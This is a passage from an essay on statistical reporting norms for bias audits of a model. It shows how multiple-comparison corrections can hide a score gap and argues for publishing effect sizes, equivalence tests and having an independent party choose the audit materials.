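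The most serious objection is that a developer could use a strict correction to hide a real harm. Suppose a model scores group B 0.15 points lower in one task, with a p-value of about .0005. This difference is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests, so the developer could truthfully announce that it found no significant differences.

Under the proposed norms, the developer would also have to publish the gap of 0.15 points and its interval, 0.07 to 0.23. The report would show that the equivalence test failed and that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.20 points or more, twice the smallest gap that matters. A journalist or regulator could then ask for a new test of that one contrast, using new names and applications. This test would need no correction for the other 399 contrasts.

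The norms cannot prevent a developer from choosing tasks, names and applications that are unlikely to reveal a gap. If the audit is meant to clear a product for use, a regulator or independent auditor should choose the material, the family of tests and the smallest gap that matters before the developer sees any results.
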